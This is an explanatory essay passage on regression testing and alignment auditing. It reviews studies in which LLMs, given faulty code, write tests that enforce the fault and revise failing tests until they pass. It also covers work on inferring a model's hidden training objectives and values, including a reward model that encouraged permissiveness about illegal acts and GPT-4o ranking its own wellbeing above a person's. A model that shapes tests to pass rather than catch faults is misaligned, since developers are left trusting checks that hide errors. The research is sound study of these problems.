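The perfect repair has the lowest match rate of the four, and all of its alarms are false. So a high match rate is a sign of quality only if the tester already trusts the old version. Matching outputs are more reliable than the old version's outputs overall only if the change repaired a larger share of the wrong outputs than it broke of the right ones (r > b). The tester can't learn whether it did from the comparison, which doesn't separate repairs from breakages.

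### When sameness is what the tester wants to know

These objections don't apply when the tester wants to know whether something changed. The clearest case is refactoring, which means reorganizing code without altering what it does. In an example from Randoop's tutorial, a programmer tries to speed up multiplication by working with positive numbers and restoring the sign afterwards. A logic error makes −1 × −1 come out as −1. The answer recorded from an earlier version was 1, so the assertion fails immediately, without anyone having had to think of testing two negative numbers.

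Recording a known fault can be useful. Feathers recommends building the record first and treating any wrong results it contains as a separate problem. If the shop wants to reorganize its pricing code, it can record the prices for all 20 order sizes, including the wrong one, and reorganize until every price matches the recording. Then it can fix the mistake in a separate change. A correct fix raises one alarm, at ten items. If the programmer types "9 or more" by mistake, alarms go off at nine and ten items, and the recording helps because someone who knows the promotion can see that the price for nine shouldn't have changed.

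Changes in behavior also matter to users. Early in his career, Feathers fixed what he had been told was a bug, and users complained because they relied on the old behavior. He concludes that a system in use "becomes its own specification" in a way, and that developers need to know when they are changing its behavior, whether or not they think that behavior is right. Suppose the shop's bookkeeping program checks invoices against the same faulty threshold. It would start rejecting correct invoices on the day of the repair, so an alarm at ten items would be useful. This is a reason to warn people before the change, but not to keep the old price, which charges customers $100 instead of $90.

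The method also works without a specification. According to a presentation of Randoop, the tool's recorded tests revealed serious inconsistencies among three releases of Java's development software, two from Sun and one from IBM. Testora took about 12 minutes and $0.003 in LLM fees per pull request, so a project can afford to check every change for surprises like the one in SciPy's entropy function.

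### When a pass is reported as correctness

A regression oracle's result can be misreported as evidence that the system is correct. Duque-Torres and colleagues, for example, write that if the stored state is unchanged between versions, one can assume that the system is behaving correctly and that the change introduced no unintended behavior. The claim about the change is reasonable, at least for the runs they compared, but the claim that the system is behaving correctly doesn't follow unless the old version was correct too.

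Advice in the trade press can lead to the same mistake. *Change Code Without Fear*, in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, tells teams to accept all the recorded assertions without looking at them, since the aim is to set a baseline, not to verify the code. The advice is consistent, and the article does state its condition that the application currently works as expected. But the tests don't record that condition, so months later a team sees only that a thousand tests passed. Feathers gave a similar warning in 2002, that it is easy to forget such tests are there or, worse, to believe that they check things they don't.

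Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, distinguish conformance testing, which checks whether behavior meets an outside requirement, from regression testing, which checks whether a change has disturbed behavior that should be preserved. In their hypothetical example, a function must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the code sorts the original list instead, a test copied from the code can require the same violation that a conformance test should reveal.

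Recording more tests makes it less likely that a change goes unnoticed, but it doesn't lower e, the old version's error rate. A long run of clean releases doesn't lower it either, just as another thousand orders wouldn't have corrected Daikon's threshold of 11. Before a pass can support a claim about correctness, someone has to estimate e from another source, for example by checking a sample of the old outputs against the promotion notice.

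The reviewer's response to the alarms also matters, because an approved output becomes the reference for the next version. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a reviewer who approves all 65 differences accepts 45 new errors along with the 20 repairs. The new reference is wrong on 12.5% of inputs, and later comparisons will treat those 45 errors as correct. Rejecting all 65 differences undoes the repairs and returns the error rate to 10%. Judging every difference correctly lowers the rate to 8%, but no further, because the comparison doesn't flag the 80 inherited errors.

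## How often tests generated from faulty code preserve the fault

The example with 1,000 inputs used invented rates. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have measured real rates for tests that LLMs write. An LLM might do better than Randoop or EvoSuite, which run the code and record the result, because it also reads names, comments and documentation and has learned from a great deal of other code. If a comment in the shop's program reads "10% off for 10 or more", an LLM could write an assertion that the faulty code fails. It could also follow the code's "more than 10" and write an assertion that preserves the fault. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), an early survey, warned that tests of this second kind hinder repairs by failing on the corrected code.

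### Planted faults in three Python projects

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often tests generated from faulty code preserve the fault, using 145 pull requests that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit (IBM's framework for quantum computing) and pandas (a data-analysis library). They treated the merged code as correct and made 60,780 copies of it, each with one small fault in or near a function the pull request had changed. A typical fault replaced one comparison with another or changed a constant.

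The researchers ran each project's own tests and dropped the 24,630 of these faults that the tests caught, because developers probably wouldn't merge them. They dropped another 4,615 because the tests couldn't run properly. Some of the remaining 31,535 changes may have made no difference to what the program does. For whole numbers of items, for example, "more than 9" and "at least 10" are the same condition. To find faults that a test could detect, the researchers gave an LLM up to eight attempts at each one to write a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the faulty copy. It succeeded for 17,538 faults, all of which the projects' own tests had missed.

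The researchers then simulated a developer who doesn't know about the fault. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code, and the differences between the two. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and could revise it over up to six turns, seeing each time how the test ran on the faulty code. It never saw the correct version. This produced tests for 16,416 faults, which the researchers sorted by running them on both versions:

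| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 10 items, 10% off |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 10 items, no discount |
| Weak | passes | passes | 11 items, 10% off |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 11 items, 20% off |

The shares were as follows:

| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
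| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Most tests were weak or invalid and couldn't tell the two versions apart. Among those that could, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by 3.5 to 1 in Qiskit and pandas and by 6.5 to 1 in SciPy. The shares are uncertain because results varied so much between pull requests. In SciPy, the 95% interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests is 8.4% to 26.2%, and quite a few pull requests had none. But in all three projects, the interval for fault-enforcing tests lies entirely above the one for fault-revealing tests.

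One of the fault-enforcing tests comes from a SciPy pull request whose code checks whether an optimizer, a routine that searches for the best value, is missing. The planted fault reverses that check, so a call with the default settings raises an error. Haiku wrote a test that makes that call and requires the error, so the test passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody corrects the check.

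Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required an error in this way, much as Randoop's tests do by default. Even without these tests, the remaining fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 2.6 to 1 in every project. The study assumes that developers accept generated tests without reading them, whereas someone who read the SciPy test would probably ask why the most ordinary call should fail.

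### The rule for keeping a test

Test generators of this kind keep a test only if it passes on the existing code. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that, when the code is faulty, every test they keep is either weak or fault-enforcing. A fault-revealing test fails on the faulty code, so the generator revises or discards it. The researchers could report figures for fault-revealing tests only because they kept the tests that were still failing after the last turn.

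Applying the rule to their counts removes all 626 fault-revealing tests and leaves 11,027, of which 2,482 are fault-enforcing. The fault-enforcing share rises to 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

The revisions may also create fault-enforcing tests. If a model's first draft of a test for the shop expects 10% off ten items and fails, the easiest way to make it pass is to change the expected value to 0%, as in Feathers's recipe for characterization tests. The published counts cover only the final version of each test, so they don't show how many drafts revealed the fault before being revised to enforce it.

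The rule has a practical purpose, since most failing tests are bad tests. In this study, 5,389 tests failed on the faulty code, and 4,763 of them also failed on the correct code. A developer who investigated every failure would have found a real fault in about one case out of nine. But the rule also prevents a generator from reporting a fault in the code it works from. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) raise this problem with two such tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. They argue that only a failing test can expose a bug.

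### What happens to the tests as the project changes

Charoosaei and colleagues checked whether ordinary development soon breaks or removes fault-enforcing tests, which would limit the harm they do. They followed 2,480 of the tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, planting the same fault again in each new version. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty lines, so the fault no longer existed. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, because changes elsewhere in the code made the fault cause a crash.

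The researchers also checked whether tests that developers wrote later would have caught the faults. At least one such test failed on the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. These figures leave out other ways of finding a bug, such as user reports, which were impossible because the faults were never in the released software. The survival rates therefore show that routine changes seldom disturb a test that enforces a fault, but they don't measure how long a real fault would last.

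In a third experiment, the researchers simulated 246 project histories, adding a fault and its fault-enforcing test at one pull request after another until some versions contained 24 faults. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them. Interference from other faults made a test reject its own fault only 55 times in 44,974 runs. The projects' own tests definitely caught between 14% and 30% of the faults. Charoosaei and colleagues call the experiment a deliberately adverse stress test. It uses only faults that already have a fault-enforcing test, so it can't predict how fast such tests would build up in a real project.

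All the faults in the study are artificial, and real mistakes are often more complicated than a reversed comparison. When the researchers read the fault-revealing tests, they found that many concerned obvious, unrealistic faults, so models may reveal real faults even less often. Only one model wrote the tests. A stronger model might notice more faults, or it might more reliably follow the instruction to make the test pass.

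The rates apply only to pull requests that contain a fault the project's tests missed. If one pull request in 20 contained such a fault, between 0.4% and 0.8% of all generated tests would be fault-enforcing. That share is small, but nobody can identify these tests by running them on the current code, because they pass like the rest.

### Right and wrong code, right and wrong assertions

The rule for keeping tests can't be the whole explanation if models are already biased toward assertions that match the code. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested for this bias in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* They gave four models code from 24 Java projects, each time with a test containing one assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The code was either correct or contained a planted fault, and the assertion was either correct or wrong, which gives four combinations.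 The table shows the share of correct answers when the prompt also included the documentation and the surrounding class. It also includes results for GPT-5-mini, a newer model that they later tested on correct assertions only.

| Model | Right code, right assertion | Faulty code, right assertion | Right code, wrong assertion | Faulty code, wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
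| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% | – | – |

The first two columns use the same assertions and differ only in the code. Every model recognized fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. GPT-5-mini was the best on correct code but had the largest drop, 27 percentage points. In one case, a model rejected a correct assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", a value that came from the planted fault. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy didn't change the pattern.

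Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models mainly capture what a program does, not what it should do. The table supports a weaker claim, because a model that followed the code completely would reject nearly every correct assertion about faulty code, and GPT-5-mini accepted 65% of them. The high scores in the last column don't show that a model would reject assertions that match the planted fault, because the researchers only required the wrong assertions to fail on the correct code. A model could score well there and still accept "ten items, no discount" for the shop's program.

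Models were more accurate when tests used meaningful names. A developer might name a test "shouldThrowForExistingPath", which shows what should happen, whatever the code does. When the researchers replaced such names with "test0" and "var0", as in EvoSuite's tests, accuracy fell by up to 15 points, though by only 2.4 points for GPT-3.5-turbo when it was shown the whole class. This suggests that models use hints about intended behavior when a test contains them.

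### Tests written after faulty code

In a follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models write whole tests instead of judging assertions. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, first wrote programs for tasks from three public collections. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave some wrong answers, and left out those that failed more than half of the collection's own tests. The models then wrote tests for these programs, either in the same conversation after the faulty code, as happens when a user asks an assistant for a program and then for its tests, or in a new conversation with only the task description.

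Tests that the models wrote from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests they wrote when given the faulty code. All five models did worse with the code. Adding the description to the code raised detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap either.

Tests in this experiment didn't have to pass. The models could repair only tests that didn't compile, so the loss can't come from discarding tests that failed. It doesn't seem to come from poorly chosen inputs either. Tests generated from the description often reached the fault less frequently than the other tests, yet they detected it more frequently. The other tests reached inputs where the faulty program gave a wrong answer, but their assertions apparently didn't fail. They also ran nearly all of the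 code, the usual measure of a thorough test. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) also cautions that running more of a buggy program needn't mean detecting its bug.

Results on real bugs are similar, though detection rates are lower. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, used 41 examples from public software projects. Models that saw the corrected code wrote tests that detected 13.5% of the bugs, against 7.1% for models that saw the buggy code. The first figure serves only as a comparison, since a developer who has the corrected code has already found the bug. Huang and colleagues conclude that LLMs are better suited to protecting mature code than to testing new code, where the tests are more likely to "bake in" errors.

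### Assertions for working code

The results are more favorable for code that already works. Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the assertions in tests generated by EvoSuite with ones from an LLM, then counted how many planted faults each version caught. The LLM's assertions caught more faults in 11 of 12 comparisons, though never by more than 2.4 percentage points. With Codestral's assertions, for example, the tests caught 20.6% of the faults, compared with 19.5% with EvoSuite's.

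Models may do well in such comparisons partly because the programs were in their training data. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, gave models altered versions of existing programs. According to Charoosaei and colleagues, many of the resulting tests still matched the original behavior after a change had altered it. If models have memorized the original, that could help them detect a fault in a famous library, but not in the shop's discount code, which was not in their training data.

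Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (*Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, 2025) avoided testing models on assertions they might have seen in training. They collected 13,866 assertions that developers of 135 Java projects had written after the models' training data ended, removed each one from its test, and asked ten openly available models to supply it. The best models produced text that contained the original assertion, or was part of it, about 29% of the time. This figure understates their ability, because two assertions can make the same check in different words.

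For a better measure, the researchers planted faults in four of the projects. Tests with a model's assertions caught 43% of the faults on average, tests with the developers' assertions caught 45%, and tests with no assertions caught 19%. The first two averages are close only because of one project, where the model's assertions caught 79% and the developers' caught 61%. In the other three, the developers' assertions caught more. The sample is also small. Of 79 generated assertions, 32 didn't compile and eight failed, so the comparison used only the remaining 39.

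In both studies, the model wrote assertions for code that the researchers took to be correct, and the faults came afterwards. The scores therefore measure how well the assertions would catch a later change, not whether the model would detect a fault already present. Molinelli and colleagues checked the eight failing assertions by hand and found them all wrong, but they note that on faulty code, a failing assertion could be correct and expose a real bug.

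### Real bugs and inputs that trigger them

Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, started from buggy code, using 36 real bugs from Java projects. The bugs were all more recent than the training data of the two models tested, StarCoder and GPT-4o mini. For each bug, they took a test that exposed it, removed the assertion, and asked a model for a new one. A model succeeded if the completed test failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected version.

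| What the model saw | Assertions that exposed the bug | Assertions that compiled | Share of compiling assertions that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test | 41% | 49% | 83% |
| The test and the buggy method | 40% | 59% | 68% |
| The test and the whole buggy class | 54% | 76% | 70% |

Seeing the code helped the models write assertions that compiled, but a smaller share of those assertions exposed the bug than when the models worked without the code. This fits the other evidence that models shown faulty code tend to write assertions that match its behavior. Another possible reason is that only the easiest tests may have compiled when the models couldn't see the code.

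Even so, success rates of 40% to 54% are far above Haiku's 2.4% to 4.8% rate of fault-revealing tests for the Python projects. Bodicoat and colleagues gave the models inputs certain to trigger the bug and didn't ask for a passing test, whereas Haiku had to find its own inputs and kept revising each test until it passed. In the shop example, the models in Bodicoat's study would be asked what discount an order of exactly ten items should get. Haiku would have to think of trying ten items, and then leave the test unchanged when it failed.

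## Inferring an AI model's objective from its outputs

Evaluators can infer an AI model's objective from its recorded behavior, much as Daikon infers a program's properties from its recorded runs. They can't read the objective directly, because no line in the model states it the way a line of code can state a condition such as "more than 10".

The main method for inferring a model's objective from its outputs is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each situation, and trains a model to act in ways that score highly. Training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it writes in reply.

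Inferring a model's objective from its outputs is specification mining applied to goals. It similarly assumes that the observed behavior is mostly good by the standard the evaluator hopes to recover. Given the shop's discount code, the method would find a reward function that favors charging full price for ten items, and usually it would find many. If training made a model's replies both more polite and shorter, a reward for politeness, a reward for brevity and any mixture of the two may all fit the records. Researchers call this non-identifiability, and it arises even when none of the behavior was a mistake.

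### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) present a method for measuring this ambiguity and trying to reduce it. They tested it on models whose reward they knew. They trained a copy of a baseline language model to write less offensive text, using the score of a toxicity classifier (a separate model that rates how offensive a text is) as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the outputs of the baseline and the trained copy.

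The trained model and the baseline each complete the same prompt in about 20 tokens (word pieces), producing the texts o⁺ and o⁻. The method turns each text into a list of features φ(o), which are numbers taken from a language model's internal representation. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(o) = θ · φ(o), so the task is to find the weights θ.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects the weights to the pairs. It gives the probability that o⁺ is the preferred text as

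P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α θ · Δφ))

where Δφ = φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻) and α is a fixed constant. If both texts have the same reward, P is 50%. If the exponent is −2, P is 88%.

Many sets of weights may fit, so the researchers estimate a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the pairs. They start with a normal distribution centered on zero for every weight and add the pairs in five rounds, using each round's result as the starting point for the next. A wide posterior means many different rewards still fit. They then use the average weights to define a reward and train the baseline model on it. The audit succeeds if this run matches the original training in how the reward rises, how far the model moves from the baseline, and how much toxicity falls.

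The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bou and colleagues also tried the method on a helpfulness task, with a different model supplying the known reward. The table gives results for the two largest models. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen good text (non-toxic or helpful) gets a higher inferred reward than a randomly chosen bad one.

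| Task | Model | Pairs where the trained model's text scores higher | Good text outscores bad text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 83% |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 70% |

Training Llama-3.2-1B on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier did, as long as the reward weights came from round 2 or later. Training on the first-round weights produced replies such as "Edit. And", which contain no offensive words but make no sense. The posterior can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, uncertainty about the reward separated the affected outputs from the others far better than the toxicity score did.

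### Success as reproduction

Bou and colleagues take the match between the two training runs as strong evidence that they recovered the model's true training objective. They could check this because they had the classifier, just as researchers who plant an objective in a model know what an auditor should find. An auditor of someone else's model would have only its outputs, and could test only whether a model trained on the inferred reward behaves like the original model.

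The pairs can't show that the trained model behaves well, because its text always counts as preferred, without anyone comparing it with the other text. Even on prompts selected as high-risk, the baseline models wrote toxic text only about 12% to 26% of the time, so in most pairs probably neither text was toxic. Bou and colleagues don't assume that the trained model is perfect, and the Bradley-Terry formula tolerates occasional bad examples, but it can't correct a consistent fault.

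Suppose the classifier rates harmless text in some dialect as toxic. Training then teaches the model to avoid the dialect. In the pairs, texts without the dialect tend to rank above texts with it, so the inferred reward penalizes the dialect, and a model trained on that reward avoids it too. If the same classifier measures the outcome, toxicity scores fall as they did the first time. The audit then meets its criteria for success with an inferred reward that accurately reproduces the classifier's bias.

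Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use a related method, and one of their equations shows why this happens. Apart from scaling and a constant for each prompt, the reward they infer for a text is

log (probability that the trained model writes it / probability that the baseline writes it)

A text scores highly if training made the model more likely to produce it, for whatever reason. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. Models trained on the inferred rewards did about as well as the originals, winning 48% to 52% of their comparisons. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behavior.

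### Why the posterior narrows

Bou and colleagues treat a narrowing posterior as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. If it widened, they would suspect conflicting data or a wrong assumption about the form of the reward. But under their assumptions the posterior narrows whatever the pairs contain. Let s be the standard deviation of one weight. When the fitting procedure has converged, a round changes it as follows:

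1/s² (new) = 1/s² (old) + Σ α² · E[P(1 − P)] · Δφ²

The sum is over the pairs, Δφ is the difference in that one feature, and E is an average over the fitted weights. No term can be negative, so s never increases. Swapping the preferred and rejected texts changes the sign of Δφ but leaves its square unchanged.

The posterior can therefore become narrow around a wrong answer when the true reward lies outside the assumed family. Suppose a developer trains a model to write replies of exactly 100 words, and an auditor assumes that the reward is a weight multiplied by length. Half of the baseline's replies have 50 words and the other half have 150. The trained model's reply is the longer one in half the pairs and the shorter one in the rest, so the best-fitting weight is zero. If the auditor measures length in units of 50 words and starts with s = 1 and α = 1, each pair adds about a quarter to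 1/s²:

| Pairs | Standard deviation of the weight (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.5 |
| 396 | 0.1 |
| 9,996 | 0.02 |

After nearly 10,000 pairs, the posterior probability that length is irrelevant is close to 1, although the developer rewarded only length. Similarly, with Daikon's statistical filter, more days of records from the faulty till only strengthened the support for a wrong rule.

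Checking predictions would expose this error, because the inferred reward would rank only half the pairs correctly. The Alignment Auditor's accuracy of about 75% is therefore better evidence than the narrowing. In one comparison, running five rounds instead of one reduced the posterior's log volume from −196 to −897, while pairwise accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.2% and accuracy on single texts improved somewhat. If both runs used the same data, exact calculation would give the same posterior after one round or five, so the difference in volume came from the approximation. Bou and colleagues list the linear reward among their method's limitations.

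### Training incentives in plain language

Nobody can read a list of weights on a model's internal features the way a shop employee can read Daikon's rule and object to the 11. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a tool that describes training incentives in words. The developer must supply copies of the model saved during training and the reward signal used to train it, because outputs from a finished model are not enough. Developers can have that signal without knowing what it encourages, because it often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to score texts using people's choices between them.

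Obj-Disco adds one objective at a time. It looks for prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward poorly, shows an LLM how replies to those prompts changed during training, and has it describe the main trend, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Other LLMs score replies on each candidate objective, and the tool selects the candidate that most reduces the prediction error. It keeps that objective only if several LLM judges give similar scores using its description and the model's score on it changes predictably over training. The result is a short list of weighted objectives.

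Chen and colleagues report that these lists consistently capture over 90% of reward behavior. They calculate this by training a new model on the list, then dividing its average score on the original reward by the score of the model trained on that reward directly. If the original model averages 10 points and the new one 9.2, the figure is 92%. This measures how much of the score the new model recovers, not what share of the incentives the list includes. If 9.2 of the 10 points came from clear answers and 0.8 from willingness to discuss crimes, a list that left out the second incentive could still score 92%.

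In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a model with a public reward model designed for helpfulness. In one trial, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length, and only 0.08 to an unwanted objective, "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". It found at least one unwanted objective in 20 of 34 trials (58.8%), while a fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance did so in 44.1%. A simpler method, which asked an LLM for a full list of objectives from a random sample of replies, never found one, even though in other experiments it sometimes scored nearly as high as Obj-Disco at capturing reward behavior.

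An auditor who ran Obj-Disco only once would thus have had about a 41% chance of seeing no unwanted objective. Another LLM, acting as a judge, decided whether an objective was unwanted. The reward model couldn't have made that judgment, since it was the source of the incentive.

The tool also selects example replies to help people understand each objective. Participants who saw such examples picked the matching objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer would therefore need the written description as well as the examples.

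### Utilities fitted to forced choices

An evaluator without training records can still ask a model to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question offered two outcomes and required the answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often each outcome won.

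They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number representing how strongly the model favors it. They assumed that the utility of x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), which gives

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

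These utilities predicted the choices better for larger models. The largest models also rarely chose in circles, with a probability below 1% of picking x over y, y over z and then z over x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country with the curve a ln(N) + b, then compared the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. But the exact rates are sensitive to errors in the fit. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, a gap of 2.3a between them means a rate of 10 to 1, and an error of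 only 0.7a in that gap doubles or halves the rate.

### How stable the choices are

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated under superficial changes to the questions, such as translating them, adding typing errors, changing the wording or relabeling the options. The order of the options did affect some close choices, where GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better.

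*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats the same pattern as a response to surface form, not a preference. It tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, and in the worst cases fewer than 10% of answers stayed the same when the order of the options changed. Averaging across both orders can't settle which interpretation is right, because an indifferent model and one that always answers "A" both end up at 50%. Even with order, wording and labels controlled, one ranking may not be enough. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one does.

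Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used an LLM to help write three less attractive and three more attractive versions of each. They had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements. If a model's values are coherent, making an outcome more attractive should never make the model choose it less often. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this condition. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the more attractive one 97.3% of the time, so unclear wording can't explain the failures.

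The test is strict, because a single small dip fails a sequence even if it rises overall, as most did. It can also be too lenient, because a model that ignored the differences between versions would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its choices barely changed from version to version. Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more coherent. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models they tested by 17 to 33 percentage points.

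A model's choices can also be consistent without affecting what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave each model writing tasks framed as a competition. If its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. LLM judges that weren't told which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges preferred text written under a plain instruction to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement.

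Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Those questions still asked for a choice, unlike the writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost, and other tasks might give a different result. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers attitudes to risk from single-token answers, and it also leaves open whether those attitudes persist when a model reasons at length.

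### An objective to read or a standard to follow

GPT-4o's exchange rates are useful even if they predict only its answers to forced-choice questions. They summarize a pattern that would be hard to notice in thousands of separate choices, in a form that people can understand and reject, such as "ten American lives for one Japanese life." Mazeika and colleagues rejected such values and tried retraining a small model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

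Their objection to the exchange rates rests on independent evidence, meaning information about what people want that didn't come from the system being judged. The assembly is less independent because an LLM played its citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, so the new standard was largely another model's output.

Beigi and colleagues also need outside information to judge the rewards they infer. They break each reward into features and treat a feature as suspect if it contributes unusually strongly to a small set of replies already known to have earned high scores for bad reasons, such as padding. Without these known examples, the method could show that a feature raises the reward, but not whether it should. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues infer the costs that best explain a model's decisions, then test whether prompting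 can make the model follow preferences that a user specifies, which serve as the standard.

Inferring an objective from a model's outputs amounts to endorsing the model's behavior only if the inferred objective is then used as the standard for how a model should behave. A company would be doing this if it reported that the inferred objective reproduced its model's behavior as proof that the model was aligned, or if it trained its next model on a reward inferred from the current one. The Alignment Auditor trains a model on an inferred reward in its final stage, which is a reasonable way to test whether the researchers recovered the classifier's preferences. But if a company built its next product this way, and the original classifier had penalized a harmless dialect, the new model would inherit that bias and the result would count as a success in the audit.

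## Why behavior alone cannot separate a goal from a mistake

To infer an objective from a model's outputs, an evaluator has to assume something about how well the model pursues it, as the Alignment Auditor does with the Bradley-Terry formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't determine both an agent's goal and where it fails to pursue that goal, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. Their paper is about human preferences, so applying it to AI models is an inference, though the proofs use nothing specific to people.

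### A planner applied to a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by two parts: a reward function R, whose scores R(s, a) for action a in situation s lie between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A perfect planner turns any reward function R into the policy that collects the most reward, while a poor one might look only one step ahead. The observer sees only the policy π and has to choose among the compatible pairs (p, R), those for which p(R) = π.

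The paper's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that turns every reward function into π. Observing the agent therefore can't rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that produces π for some reward function remains possible.

Suppose an observer considers a finite list of reward functions and N possible policies, and treats every planner as equally likely. For any reward function R, a fraction 1/N of the planners turn R into the observed policy π. The observed behavior therefore has the same probability under every reward function, so seeing it doesn't change the observer's opinion about R. To learn anything about R, the observer must consider some planners more likely than others before seeing the behavior.

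### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann call three compatible pairs degenerate. One combines a reward of zero for everything with an indifferent planner, which produces π regardless of the reward. Under this pair, the agent has no goal, so it can't make mistakes.

Another uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and this reward function:

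R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

Only the action the agent takes earns a point, so the greedy planner picks it. The agent wants to do exactly what it does and never fails. The remaining pair reverses both signs. Its reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Its planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so this agent wants to avoid everything it does and fails every time.

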